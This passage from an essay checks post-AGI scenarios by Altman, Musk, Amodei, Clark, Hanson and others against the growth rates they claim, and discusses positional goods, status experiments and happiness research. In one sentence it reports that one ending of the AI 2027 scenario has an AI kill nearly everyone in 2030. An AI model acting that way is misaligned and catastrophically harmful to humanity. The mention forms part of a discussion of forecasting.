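It could also buy longer lives. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as people get richer, extra goods such as a third car add less and less to their lives, while an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they have. They calculated that it would therefore make sense for Americans to spend more than 30 percent of GDP on health by the middle of the century. Ten more healthy years would lengthen the life of someone who would have died at 80 by an eighth. If medical research could deliver that, it would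 probably be worth more to most people than anything else they could buy with $8,300 an hour.

### Why growth can't make everyone first

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Machines can make more of most goods, but a positional good is valuable because it is better or rarer than what others have. Some positional goods are physically scarce, like a house on a quiet beach, which stops being quiet if everyone can get there. Others are scarce because they are places in a ranking. Even if growth improved every school in a country, only a tenth of pupils could be in the top tenth.

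*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) summarizes a 1985 model by the American economist Robert Frank, in which people's satisfaction from a positional good depends partly on their percentile rank in owning it. Each buyer who moves up pushes somebody else down but ignores that harm, so people as a group spend too much on positional goods and too little on everything else.

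Some ways of competing for status would use up more of a fast-growing economy's output than others. When families bid for the one house on a hill, the price rises with their incomes, but the seller can spend the extra money on robots or restaurant meals, so the bidding doesn't use up any output.

Contests waste resources when people compete by using them up. South Korean families spent about 29 trillion won on private tutoring in 2024, and four in five schoolchildren received some. The children learn something from it, but the tutoring doesn't create more places at the most prestigious universities. Still, the spending came to only a little over 1 percent of GDP, even though this is one of the fiercest educational contests in the world. The evenings the children give up are probably a larger loss than the money, and those evenings would be just as scarce in an economy nine times the size.

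Growth would also make existing status symbols less exclusive. Imas and Madarász mention a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which lowering the income needed for an exclusive credit card made existing customers more interested in a more expensive one. At 25 percent annual growth, somebody on half the required income would qualify in a little over three years, so the bank would have to keep raising the requirement to keep the card exclusive. Goods that become cheap lose their prestige. Pineapples, for example, were once so expensive in 18th-century England that hosts reportedly rented them to display at parties.

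Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, expects status to depend more on social skill and to split into many separate fields, each with its own idea of excellence. A junior academic envies a colleague who got promoted much more than she envies a hedge fund manager. If 100,000 people split into a thousand groups of a hundred, 10,000 of them can be in a top ten, compared with only ten in a single ranking. Willemyns adds that even a small field can have a steep hierarchy, since the best reviewer of fountain pens may get nearly all the readers. A reader replied that schools can teach accounting much more easily than charm, so a society that rewarded charm might give people fewer ways to rise.

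Splitting status competition among separate hobbies would probably improve life for people who care about fountain pens, chess or gardening. It would help parents less, because parents with different hobbies still want their children in the same few schools.

### Paying for what others can't have

Imas and Madarász tested how much people will pay for exclusivity itself. They offered 118 people in a university laboratory a chance to buy a custom T-shirt with money they had just earned. Anyone who bid more than a randomly drawn price got a shirt at that price, so nobody had to outbid anyone else. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who couldn't buy. That doubled the median bid of the remaining people, from $2.50 to $5.

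In an online version, 100 people said how much they would pay for an art print if everyone could buy it, and how much if 40 of them, chosen at random, couldn't. The median rose 50 percent, from $4 to $6, though Imas's essay describes this as nearly doubling.

The effect depended on whether the people who missed out wanted the print. In another experiment, buyers knew that the others in their group wanted it at least as much as they did. About half then bid more as the number of people who might miss out rose, and a fifth bid less. When buyers knew that the others wanted it less, exclusion made no clear difference. Imas and Madarász's model, in simplified form, is

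value to the buyer = own liking + α × (the keenest excluded person's liking − own liking)

where the second part counts only if the excluded person likes the thing more, and α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what that person can't. If a buyer likes a print enough to pay $4, somebody shut out would have paid $10, and α is 0.5, the buyer will pay $7. The extra $3 of enjoyment depends entirely on another person's disappointment, so no amount of growth could give it to everybody.

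These preferences give sellers a reason to turn customers away. In the online experiment, a seller would have made more profit by excluding 40 people at random, as long as each print cost at least $2 to make. If prints cost less to make, selling to everyone could be more profitable. Advanced AI and robots might make many goods so cheap to produce that sellers would have less reason to keep them exclusive. The experiments involved small sums and a single purchase, so they give only a rough idea of what people would do with a fortune.

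Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for physical prints that came with different descriptions of AI's role. *What will be scarce?* reports that being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and of AI-made work by 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as easy to make again, however many copies exist. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) quotes what seems to be the same study as finding that even "trace amounts of AI involvement" substantially reduced a print's value. But a 21 percent increase is still sizable, so a rare object could confer some status even if no person helped make it.

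In other experiments, too, people cared who made a thing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which the same painting got lower ratings for beauty and worth when it was labeled as machine-made, even when participants said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies in which listeners preferred AI songs until they learned where the songs came from. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which labeling art as human-made led people to value it more only when they saw it next to art labeled as AI-made.

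It is less clear that people would pay for this preference. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people, some of whom believed a person had written it. They report in Stuff (2025) that most readers spent as much time and money on the story whether or not they believed this. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes their conclusion that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". The difference may be that people read a story once but own a print. If so, human work would confer status mainly when it is in limited supply, as with original paintings, dinners with a famous cook or seats at a small concert, and much less when people can download it.

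Buyers would also need proof that a person made what they were buying. The Irish Times points out that machine-made imitations could undercut real artisans, since most people can't tell the difference. Some illustrators already film themselves at work for their customers.

### Does a richer country become a happier one?

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health. They asked whether people would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Far fewer were willing to accept less vacation time in order to have more than others. Because the choices were hypothetical, the share of people who would actually take half the money is probably smaller.

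Real pay produces similar reactions, though, especially when people can see what others earn. David Card and colleagues told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their coworkers' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their kind of job in their department became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more didn't become measurably happier. In 2001, Norwegian newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online, and Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimates that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent.

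If comparison matters this much, growth that raises everyone's income might not make people happier. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that it doesn't. Richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but he found that average happiness in the United States had not risen with income since the 1940s. He later made the same argument about Japan. Between 1958 and 1987, income per person there grew fivefold and refrigerators and color televisions reached nearly every home, but average life satisfaction barely changed.

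Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers re-examined the Japanese surveys in 2008 and found that the questions had changed. Until 1963 the most positive answer was roughly "generally satisfied, though not in every way", and 18 percent chose it. In 1964 the top answer became "completely satisfied", and only 4 percent chose it. While the question stayed the same, satisfaction mostly rose with income. Across many countries, they found that growth raised satisfaction by about as much as the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor people would predict. They accepted that the United States was an exception, because average happiness there had not risen since the 1970s although the country had become much richer.

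Easterlin continued to defend the paradox, arguing that his critics mixed up short-run recoveries with long-run growth. China may be his most relevant case for an economy transformed by AI, because it is the largest example of very fast growth. Chinese consumption per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, but Easterlin and colleagues found in surveys that life satisfaction fell through the 1990s and had only roughly recovered by 2010. They blamed unemployment and the loss of the housing, health care and pensions that state firms had provided. The early surveys covered mostly cities, where those losses were worst, but China's experience still suggests that people can get much richer and feel less secure.

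Recent studies have made the strict version of the paradox harder to defend. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers settled a disagreement about whether money stops improving people's moods above a certain income. They found that happiness kept rising with income well past $100,000 for most Americans, and leveled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so. But they compared people at one moment, so they couldn't separate the benefit of having more money from that of having more than others.

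Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik think the surveys hide real progress because people change what they mean by the numbers. Someone who rated their life 7 out of 10 in 1955 might rate the same life a 5 today, having seen what is possible. Prati and Senik used American surveys that asked people to rate both their present and past lives. After correcting for the shifting scale, they found that American well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The correction relies on people's memories of how they used to feel, which are often inaccurate.

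In international surveys that ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, doubling income goes with roughly half a point more. Americans now average about 6.7. If that pattern held, ten years of 25 percent growth would bring them to 8.3, well above Finland, the happiest country in recent rankings. Thirty years would bring them to 11.5, which is above the top of the ladder, so either income would stop mattering so much or people would start using the numbers differently.

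People also compare their income with their own past. If they compare it with what they had three years ago, at 25 percent growth they would have almost twice as much, and they might stay pleased for as long as that growth lasted. A slowdown to 5 percent would then be a severe disappointment, even though few rich countries grow that fast today. In the two-sector price calculation, growth fell from 20 percent to 3 percent over thirty years, so people who judge their income this way could become steadily less satisfied over that period even as they got richer.

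### How much of the gain would rank absorb?

A simple formula shows what is at stake between people who think rank would swallow the gains and people who don't:

satisfaction = log(own income) − s × log(average income)

Here s is the share of income's effect that comes from comparison. If s is 0, people care only about their own income, and if it is 1, they care only about how their income compares with the average. The table shows the results after ten years of 25 percent annual growth in average income. Each figure is the change in a person's income that would feel the same if nobody else's income had changed.

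| Share that comes from comparison | Own income also grows 25 percent a year | Own income grows 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 3.1 times | 0.4 times |
| Three quarters | 1.7 times | 0.23 times |
| All | no change | 0.13 times |

If comparison with others accounts for three quarters of the effect, someone whose income keeps up with the average would still feel as if it had risen by about 70 percent while everyone else's stayed the same. Ten years of 2 percent growth would feel like a rise of only 5 percent. Competition for status could therefore offset most of the gain and still leave people feeling much better off than they would under ordinary growth.

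The right-hand column is more worrying. Even if only half the effect comes from comparison, a worker whose income grew by 2 percent a year would feel as though it had fallen by 60 percent, and would need raises of almost 12 percent a year to avoid feeling poorer. Nobody knows the true value of s. Erzo Luttmer found in American data that a rise in neighbors' earnings reduced people's happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own income, which would put s close to 1. Other studies find much smaller effects, and some find that people like having richer neighbors, perhaps because they expect to become richer too.

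The formula covers only income, and much of what people want has little to do with rank. An antibiotic works just as well if the neighbors have it too. In 1900 nearly one in five American children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in a hundred do, which benefits parents whether or not they are ahead of other parents. If safer cars prevented most of the about 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, the people saved would gain whatever their position in society. Free time also seems to have little to do with rank, since vacation was where Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared least about having more than others.

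Health is partly tied to status, however. Michael Marmot's study of British civil servants, which began in 1967, found that men in the lowest grade were about three times as likely to die within ten years as men in the highest. Differences in smoking, blood pressure and other known risks explained only part of the gap. Some of the men may have stayed in the lowest grade because they were already ill. But if low rank itself damages health, people who fell far behind in a boom could lose some of the health they had gained from better medicine.

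The view that growth would improve lives regardless of rank looks stronger for people whose incomes roughly keep up with the average, because they would get the medicine, the safety and the free time without falling behind others. For people whose incomes fell to a seventh of the average, the view could be right or wrong, depending largely on whether they got the new treatments at the same time as everyone else or five years later.

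Frank also wants to change what the winners spend their money on, and has long proposed a consumption tax whose rate rises steeply with the amount a family spends. If every rich family responded by building a somewhat smaller mansion, the largest house on the street would still be the largest, and the money saved could go toward hospitals or longer holidays.

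## Do post-AGI scenarios describe the daily life their growth rates imply?

Some writers on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI) state a growth rate of around 25 percent a year but describe households that seem to live in a much slower economy. At 25 percent growth, the economy would be 87 times as large after twenty years. A family's income would double over the same period if it grew by only about 3.5 percent a year. Other writers describe astonishing machines but forecast ordinary growth.

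### How to check a scenario

Anyone can check a scenario with a calculator:

1. Find the yearly growth rate, g, and the number of years, n. The economy ends up (1 + g)^n times as large.
2. List everything the author says about prices, jobs, homes, savings and status.
3. Estimate how many times today's income a household would need to live as described, and call that number h. The growth rate that fits the description is h^(1/n) − 1.
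4. If the two rates differ, look for something that could explain the gap, such as heavy investment or a few owners taking most of the gains.

Suppose a novelist sets a story twenty years into an economy growing 25 percent a year. The family in it has a spare bedroom, a household robot and two holidays a year, but worries about the rent. A family might live like that on about two and a half times today's average income, which would take growth of 4.7 percent a year over those twenty years. Heavy investment can't explain the whole difference between the two growth rates. Even if consumption fell from 79 to 20 percent of output, households on average would consume 22 times as much as today, so other people must be getting most of the output. The story is consistent if it shows those people, incomplete if it never mentions them, and contradictory if everyone in it shares the output equally.

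Moll and Imas reverse this arithmetic by asking how much richer people expect to be. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) adds that growth fast enough to make people ten times richer in 15 years would make them 100 times richer in 30.

The third step takes judgment, as Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week shows. The rise in living standards he expected requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. But if hours fall with income as slowly as they have in the United States, cutting the 48-hour week of his time to 15 hours would take about 6 percent annual growth for a century. Keynes predicted growth correctly but overestimated how much people would reduce their hours as they grew richer. A gap of a few percentage points between a scenario's growth rate and the rate its daily life implies is therefore weak evidence that the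 author made a mistake.

### Altman's house

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked readers to imagine housing, education, food, clothing and everything else becoming "half as expensive every two years" for decades. If someone's income in dollars stayed the same, their purchasing power would grow by 41 percent a year and be 32 times as high after ten years.

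Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and sharing the money among all American adults. He estimated that each would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. With prices at one thirty-second of today's, that would buy what $432,000 buys now, so hardly anyone would need a salary. Altman did write that the money would buy much more than it does today, and that the payment could be larger if AI sped up growth. He didn't say how much more it would buy, which is odd because the number would have helped his case.

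His claim about housing contradicts another of his assumptions. To estimate the tax revenue, Altman assumed that land would roughly double in value over the decade, partly because its supply is fixed. Take a $400,000 home that includes $120,000 of land. After ten years, the building would cost $8,750 and the land $240,000, for a total of about $249,000. The home would get about 5 percent cheaper each year, while everything was supposed to get 29 percent cheaper each year.

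Altman partly avoids this problem by having robots build the house on land the owner already has. A family with a plot could get a very cheap house, but a young couple renting in San Francisco would still have to buy the land.

Altman's better-known essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) gives no growth rate, so its description of daily life can't be checked against one. He expects the 2030s to be wildly different in some ways, with whole classes of jobs disappearing and the world getting richer very quickly, but still expects people to love their families and "swim in lakes". Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projects growth of 30 percent a year or more but says almost nothing about households, except that regulation might keep human lawyers and doctors in work for a while.

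### A penthouse for everyone

Elon Musk's growth forecasts are among the highest anyone has made. In December 2025 he wrote on X that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months and that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years". Triple-digit growth means the economy at least doubles every year. He has also promised a "universal high income", work that becomes optional within ten to twenty years, and a penthouse for everyone.

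Suppose a good penthouse costs $5 million and an ordinary home $400,000. A family would need 12.5 times its present income to buy the penthouse as easily as it now buys the ordinary home. Its income would have to grow by 13 to 29 percent a year to reach that level in ten to twenty years. That is extremely fast, but far below 100 percent a year. A penthouse is a very modest promise if output doubles every year. If the doubling started five years from now, output would be at least 32 times today's level after ten years and about 33,000 times after twenty.

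Not every family could have a penthouse, even if robots could give each one 300 square meters, marble bathrooms and a terrace. A ten-storey building has only one top floor, and buyers pay extra for it because their neighbors live below them. Every household could have a top floor only if no home had another above it, as with bungalows, and then nobody would live above their neighbors.

If Musk meant only the space and the comfort, his growth rate would deliver far more than he promised. But no growth rate could give everyone the best view in Manhattan, if that was part of the promise.

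### What Amodei and Clark expect

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) passes the check more easily than either of the previous two. His "dream scenario" is a "20% annual GDP growth rate in the developing world", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years.

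Income per person in China is about five times as high as in sub-Saharan Africa, adjusted for price differences. Africa's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, so 20 percent annual growth in total output is about 17 percent per person. At that rate, incomes rise fivefold in ten years. For incomes to rise that much in five years, total output would have to grow by about 41 percent a year. Amodei's figures are therefore consistent if the change takes the full ten years.

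The daily life he implies is also easy to picture, because hundreds of millions of people in China live it now. Manufacturers already know how to make the refrigerators, phones and scooters, so nobody would have to invent new things for people to buy. That doesn't make 20 percent growth likely, since China's own fastest sustained growth was about 10 percent a year.

Amodei writes much less about household budgets in rich countries. He expects cures for most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan, but says little about wages and prices, except that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible and asks what most people's economic prospects would then be. He warns that AI could displace half of all entry-level office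 jobs within one to five years, and that some personal fortunes could run into the trillions.

This is consistent with the 10 to 15 percent annual growth that he has mentioned elsewhere. At that rate, the economy would be 2.6 to 4 times as large after ten years, and a family on $60,000 whose income kept pace would have between $156,000 and $243,000 a year. Millions of American families already live on that much, many of them in ordinary suburbs, so an ordinary suburb would be a fair picture of the first decade for people who still had an income.

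In October 2026, Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, gave a forecast for the whole American economy at the annual meeting of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) attributes the forecast to one of the company's internal models. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that output would rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. It describes this as nearly doubling, but the increase is 47 percent, or about 8 percent a year if it starts from 2025.

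The figure fits the extreme scenario in Anthropic's published model. If a $30 trillion economy grows by 2 percent a year for five years and AI then adds another 32.4 percent, the result is $43.9 trillion. Anthropic describes that scenario as a "completely transformed, unprecedented economy". Growth that fast would be unprecedented for the United States, but an economy of that size wouldn't be especially strange, since the country would reach it in about 19 years at 2 percent growth.

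Clark said that so much growth would require new industries and inventions. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) gives his examples of AI-designed medicines already in trials and AI running laboratory equipment remotely. A household that lives on wages might still notice little, because total labor income in the extreme scenario is only half a percent higher than it would be without AI. Wage earners as a group would live as if the economy had grown by about 2 percent a year rather than 8 percent, because the owners of capital would get nearly all the difference.

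### Scenarios that follow the growth through

*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is one of the accounts that Korinek and colleagues compare with their own extreme case. It has two endings, and neither gives a yearly growth rate. In one, "GDP growth is stratospheric" and AI systems manage the job losses so smoothly that people are glad to be replaced. The AI then kills nearly everyone in 2030, so that ending has only about two years of household economics to check.

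In the other ending, developers slow down and keep control of their AI. By 2029 robots are common, fusion power works and many diseases have cures. A universal basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in poor countries. The end of poverty is weak evidence of fast growth, because lifting everyone above the extreme poverty line would cost well under 1 percent of world output today. The fusion plants and cures are much stronger evidence, because an economy growing 25 percent a year would be only 56 percent larger after two years, and a single power plant can take longer than that to build. They suggest growth far above 25 percent.

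Kokotajlo and colleagues handle scarcity better than Musk does. A short passage in their long scenario correctly distinguishes between living comfortably and ranking above others. Everyone has enough, but inequality soars, and Manhattan penthouses move even further out of an ordinary person's reach.

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the consequences of growth in the most detail. Hanson, an economist, imagines a world in which engineers can scan human brains and run them as software, creating "ems", short for emulations. Companies can copy a good worker as often as they like, so the economy doubles about every month. At that rate, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

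Hanson starts with what an em costs to run and uses ordinary economics to work out the rest. Because anyone can copy an em, competition pushes wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware. Ordinary humans can't compete at that wage, so they retire and live on what they own. Interest rates are enormous. If a retiree's investments grew as fast as the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no investments would depend on charity or rich relatives. Ems crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling the computers is a major expense, and humans mostly live elsewhere.

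He also addresses how anyone could live through such growth, which is a problem for any story about it. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a month feels like 83 years. From its point of view, the economy grows by less than 1 percent a year, more slowly than ours does. An em could have a long and stable career in an economy that a human could not keep up with.

A reader can check each claim about wages, homes or savings against the growth rate, which is impossible with most of the other texts. The premise is peculiar, though, and might never come true. Hanson himself doesn't think such a world is close. In his post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he expects transformative AI eventually, but perhaps not before a falling population pauses innovation.

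### Extraordinary machines and 3.5 percent growth

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had to assume machines that surpass people at most mental and physical work, yet they still forecast fairly ordinary growth.

The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 121 were in the final sample. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the Forecasting Research Institute weighted their answers to correct for this. The experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took them about eight hours on average.

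Respondents first gave odds on three scenarios for AI's abilities. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and taxis drive themselves anywhere. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. But the researchers also told respondents that regulation, custom or technical problems might delay AI's use.

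For the rapid scenario, the median economist predicted average growth of 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and 3.5 percent from 2045 to 2049. For the later period, the median forecast was 4 percent among the expert forecasters, 4.5 percent among the public and 5.3 percent among AI experts. Economists also forecast several things that households would notice.

| United States | Recent level | Median economist's forecast for 2050 with rapid AI progress |
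|---|---|---|
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 |
| Labor share, on the survey's measure | 55.5 percent | 45 percent |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6 percent | 55 percent |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71 percent | 80 percent |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3 percent | 62 percent |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

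These forecasts don't fit together very well. Growth of about 3.4 percent a year makes the economy 2.3 times as large after 25 years, but the median household's income rises by only 24 percent from its 2023 level, or 0.8 percent a year. A lower labor share explains part of the gap, but total labor income would still be nearly 1.9 times as high. The typical household would gain so little only if there were many more households or if most of the extra pay went to people at the top. Perhaps nobody holds this combination of views, because the medians come from separate questions. AI experts forecast an even wider gap, with faster growth than the economists forecast but a median income of only $95,000.

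Economists' most common explanation for why such capable machines would add so little to growth was slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. Others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, noted that firms would first shift money into chips and data centers, which would yield little until productivity improved. Some expected aging populations, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. A few thought that social unrest, or large numbers of people leaving work, could reduce output.

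Slow adoption is a convincing explanation for 2030, when economists expected AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours even in the rapid scenario. That explanation is weaker for the late 2040s, when robots able to do most jobs for the cost of a human worker would have been on sale for nearly twenty years.

The Baumol effect alone can't explain the gap. For growth in the two-sector price calculation to start at 3.5 percent while everything else improved by 25 percent a year, human services would already have to make up 86 percent of spending. The economists must therefore also expect factories, farms and software to improve far more slowly than the machines would allow. That is consistent if adoption takes several decades, as it did for electricity, but such slow adoption is a strong assumption for machines that could install themselves.

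The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure. They weren't sure whether output in space would count, or whether the United States would still exist.

### Do experts doubt the AI or the economics?

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy. They had split the variation into two parts to test Cunningham's argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

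*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults and Anthropic's staff, found something closer to Cunningham's view. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seemed to roughly agree on what automation does but disagree about how much was coming.

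These results can both be right. The first covers economists forecasting long-run indicators such as GDP, and the second covers workers thinking about their own jobs. Economists who predict an ordinary 2050 are often willing to accept that AI will be extraordinarily capable, whereas workers who predict the same may not expect AI to be that good.

More recent forecasts are a little higher. In June and July 2026 the institute asked its regular expert panel about growth in advanced economies as a whole. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median of 5 percent for 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. For developing economies the median was close to 6 percent, which is about their growth rate in the 2000s and far below Amodei's 20 percent. Some respondents thought AI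 and robots would take away the factory jobs that poor countries have used to catch up.

The panel also forecast how much AI would be worth to its users. The median expert thought the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up chatbots for a month in 2026, and about $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. If 150 million Americans used chatbots in both years, the yearly value to them would rise from about $0.8 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The increase is about 6 percent of present GDP, though hardly any of it would count toward GDP. A few heavy users push up the average, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Still, a forecaster can expect both modest measured growth and large changes at home without contradiction.

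### Do 80 percent of people expect 2030 to look like 2026?

In October 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that the Forecasting Research Institute had polled economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and the public "last spring". He reported that about 80 percent of each group expected life at the end of 2030 to be much as it is now. EconoTimes repeated the figure five days later.

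The institute's summary of its March 2026 study doesn't include this finding. Neither does the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a summary of a panel survey from April and May. But Pethokoukis's four groups are the ones in the March study, where the average odds of the slow and moderate scenarios add up to 86 percent for economists, 87 percent for superforecasters and 82 percent for the public. The claim is probably a loose description of those sums.

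The figures are average probabilities, so it would be a mistake to read them as shares of people. Everyone in a group could give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and nobody would have ruled it out. The moderate scenario also looks rather different from 2026, with robots that wash dishes at human speed and taxis that can drive themselves anywhere a person can drive. Only the slow scenario might reasonably count as more of the same, and economists gave it a 39 percent chance on average.

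The spring panel survey is also evidence against the 80 percent claim, at least for a later date. On average, experts gave about a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, including an 11 percent chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. They may have underestimated near-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on programming tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

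### How the texts compare

The table shows the growth rate each author claims and the rate that the household details would suggest on their own.

| Text | Growth claimed | What happens to households | Growth that would fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything* | 41 percent a year | A home gets 5 percent cheaper a year if the buyer needs land | 5 percent | Contradiction on land, omission on what $13,500 would buy |
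| Musk's posts and speeches | at least 100 percent, in about five years | Everyone gets a penthouse in 10 to 20 years | 13 to 29 percent | Contradiction for top floors, too modest for the rest |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | 20 percent in developing countries | African incomes reach China's present level | 20 percent, over ten years | Consistent, but little on rich countries |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | 10 to 20 percent | Many office jobs go, and a few people become trillionaires | Unclear | Consistent, but little on prices or homes |
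| Clark's speech, with Anthropic's model | 8 percent until 2030 | Total pay barely higher than without AI | 2 percent | Consistent if capital owners get the gain |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | "stratospheric" | Cures, fusion, a basic income, scarce penthouses | Far above 25 percent | Consistent, but no number to check |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | doubling about every month | Humans live on investments, and wages barely cover an em's costs | About the same | Consistent |
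| Economists' rapid AI scenario | 3.5 percent | Median income up 24 percent by 2050 | 0.8 percent | Consistent if adoption takes decades and most gains go to a few |

The scenarios omit consequences of their growth rates more often than they contradict them, and both contradictions in the table are about land or position. That makes sense, because it is easy to imagine machines making more of everything and forget the things they can't make. Jobs get the most attention. Hardly anyone apart from Hanson says what would happen to interest rates, although someone with a mortgage would notice a change very quickly.

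Wages in Clark's speech and ownership in Hanson's book are consistent with the growth each describes because both use models that specify owners and workers. A writer who imagines only "people" can't say who gets the output, and so never addresses the gap between an enormous economy and a familiar household.

### In defense of ordinary-looking futures

An author may have good reasons to describe ordinary home life in a transformed economy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he usually avoids writing about AI's benefits, partly because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet. He also thinks that science-fiction trappings make people take the subject less seriously. Clark called his own figure "very outlandish", and it implied growth of only 8 percent a year. Readers might entirely dismiss a description of household budgets under 25 percent growth.

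Caution is a good reason for authors to leave out what they do not know, such as what homes will be like in 2045. But it does not excuse Altman for including both falling house prices and rising land prices in the same essay.

Scenarios also have to be readable, especially when they are fiction. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, ran a contest for hopeful visions of a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. Entrants wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life. A story needs characters whose worries readers can understand, which is harder to achieve when those characters have $5 million a year to spend.

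A writer can show rapid growth with ordinary details. A character might replace her whole kitchen on a whim, then wait four months for a human babysitter. She might turn down a job because it offered a fixed salary for three years. Each detail takes only a line, and readers learn more about the economy from it than from a flying car.

The contest's dates also suggest a stronger defense of the scenarios. If growth jumped to 25 percent when AGI arrived in 2040, the economy would be only three times as large in 2045. Most people would still live in the same buildings. A household that got its full share of that growth would live comfortably, like a family on $180,000 today, but its life would not be strange.

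Such a household might even be worse off at first. If capital stayed at three years of output, investment would take 90 percent of output, and consumption in 2045 would be less than half its 2040 level. If capital were worth only one year of output, consumption would be 2.7 times its 2040 level. A story set five years into the boom could therefore show anything from hardship to comfort and still fit the growth rate. After twenty years, neither a short time span nor heavy investment would do much to explain modest living standards.

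The last defense of these scenarios is that people would choose familiar lives even if the economy could provide much more. Altman's picture of people still swimming is a reasonable guess about how they will spend their time, since families with ten times the average income still eat dinner together, walk the dog and argue about screen time.

This works well for one family but much less well for a whole country. If nearly everyone were content with two and a half times today's income, somebody would still have to use the rest of the output of an economy 87 times as large. Otherwise there would be no reason to produce it, and growth would stop. A scenario that combines familiar lives for everyone with decades of 25 percent growth needs an explanation of where the output goes.

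Choosing a familiar life also doesn't protect a family from changing prices. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have worked hard to keep an old way of life. Yet most Amish men in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, no longer farm, partly because their own growing numbers and demand from outsiders made land expensive. Many build furniture or sheds for their richer neighbors instead.
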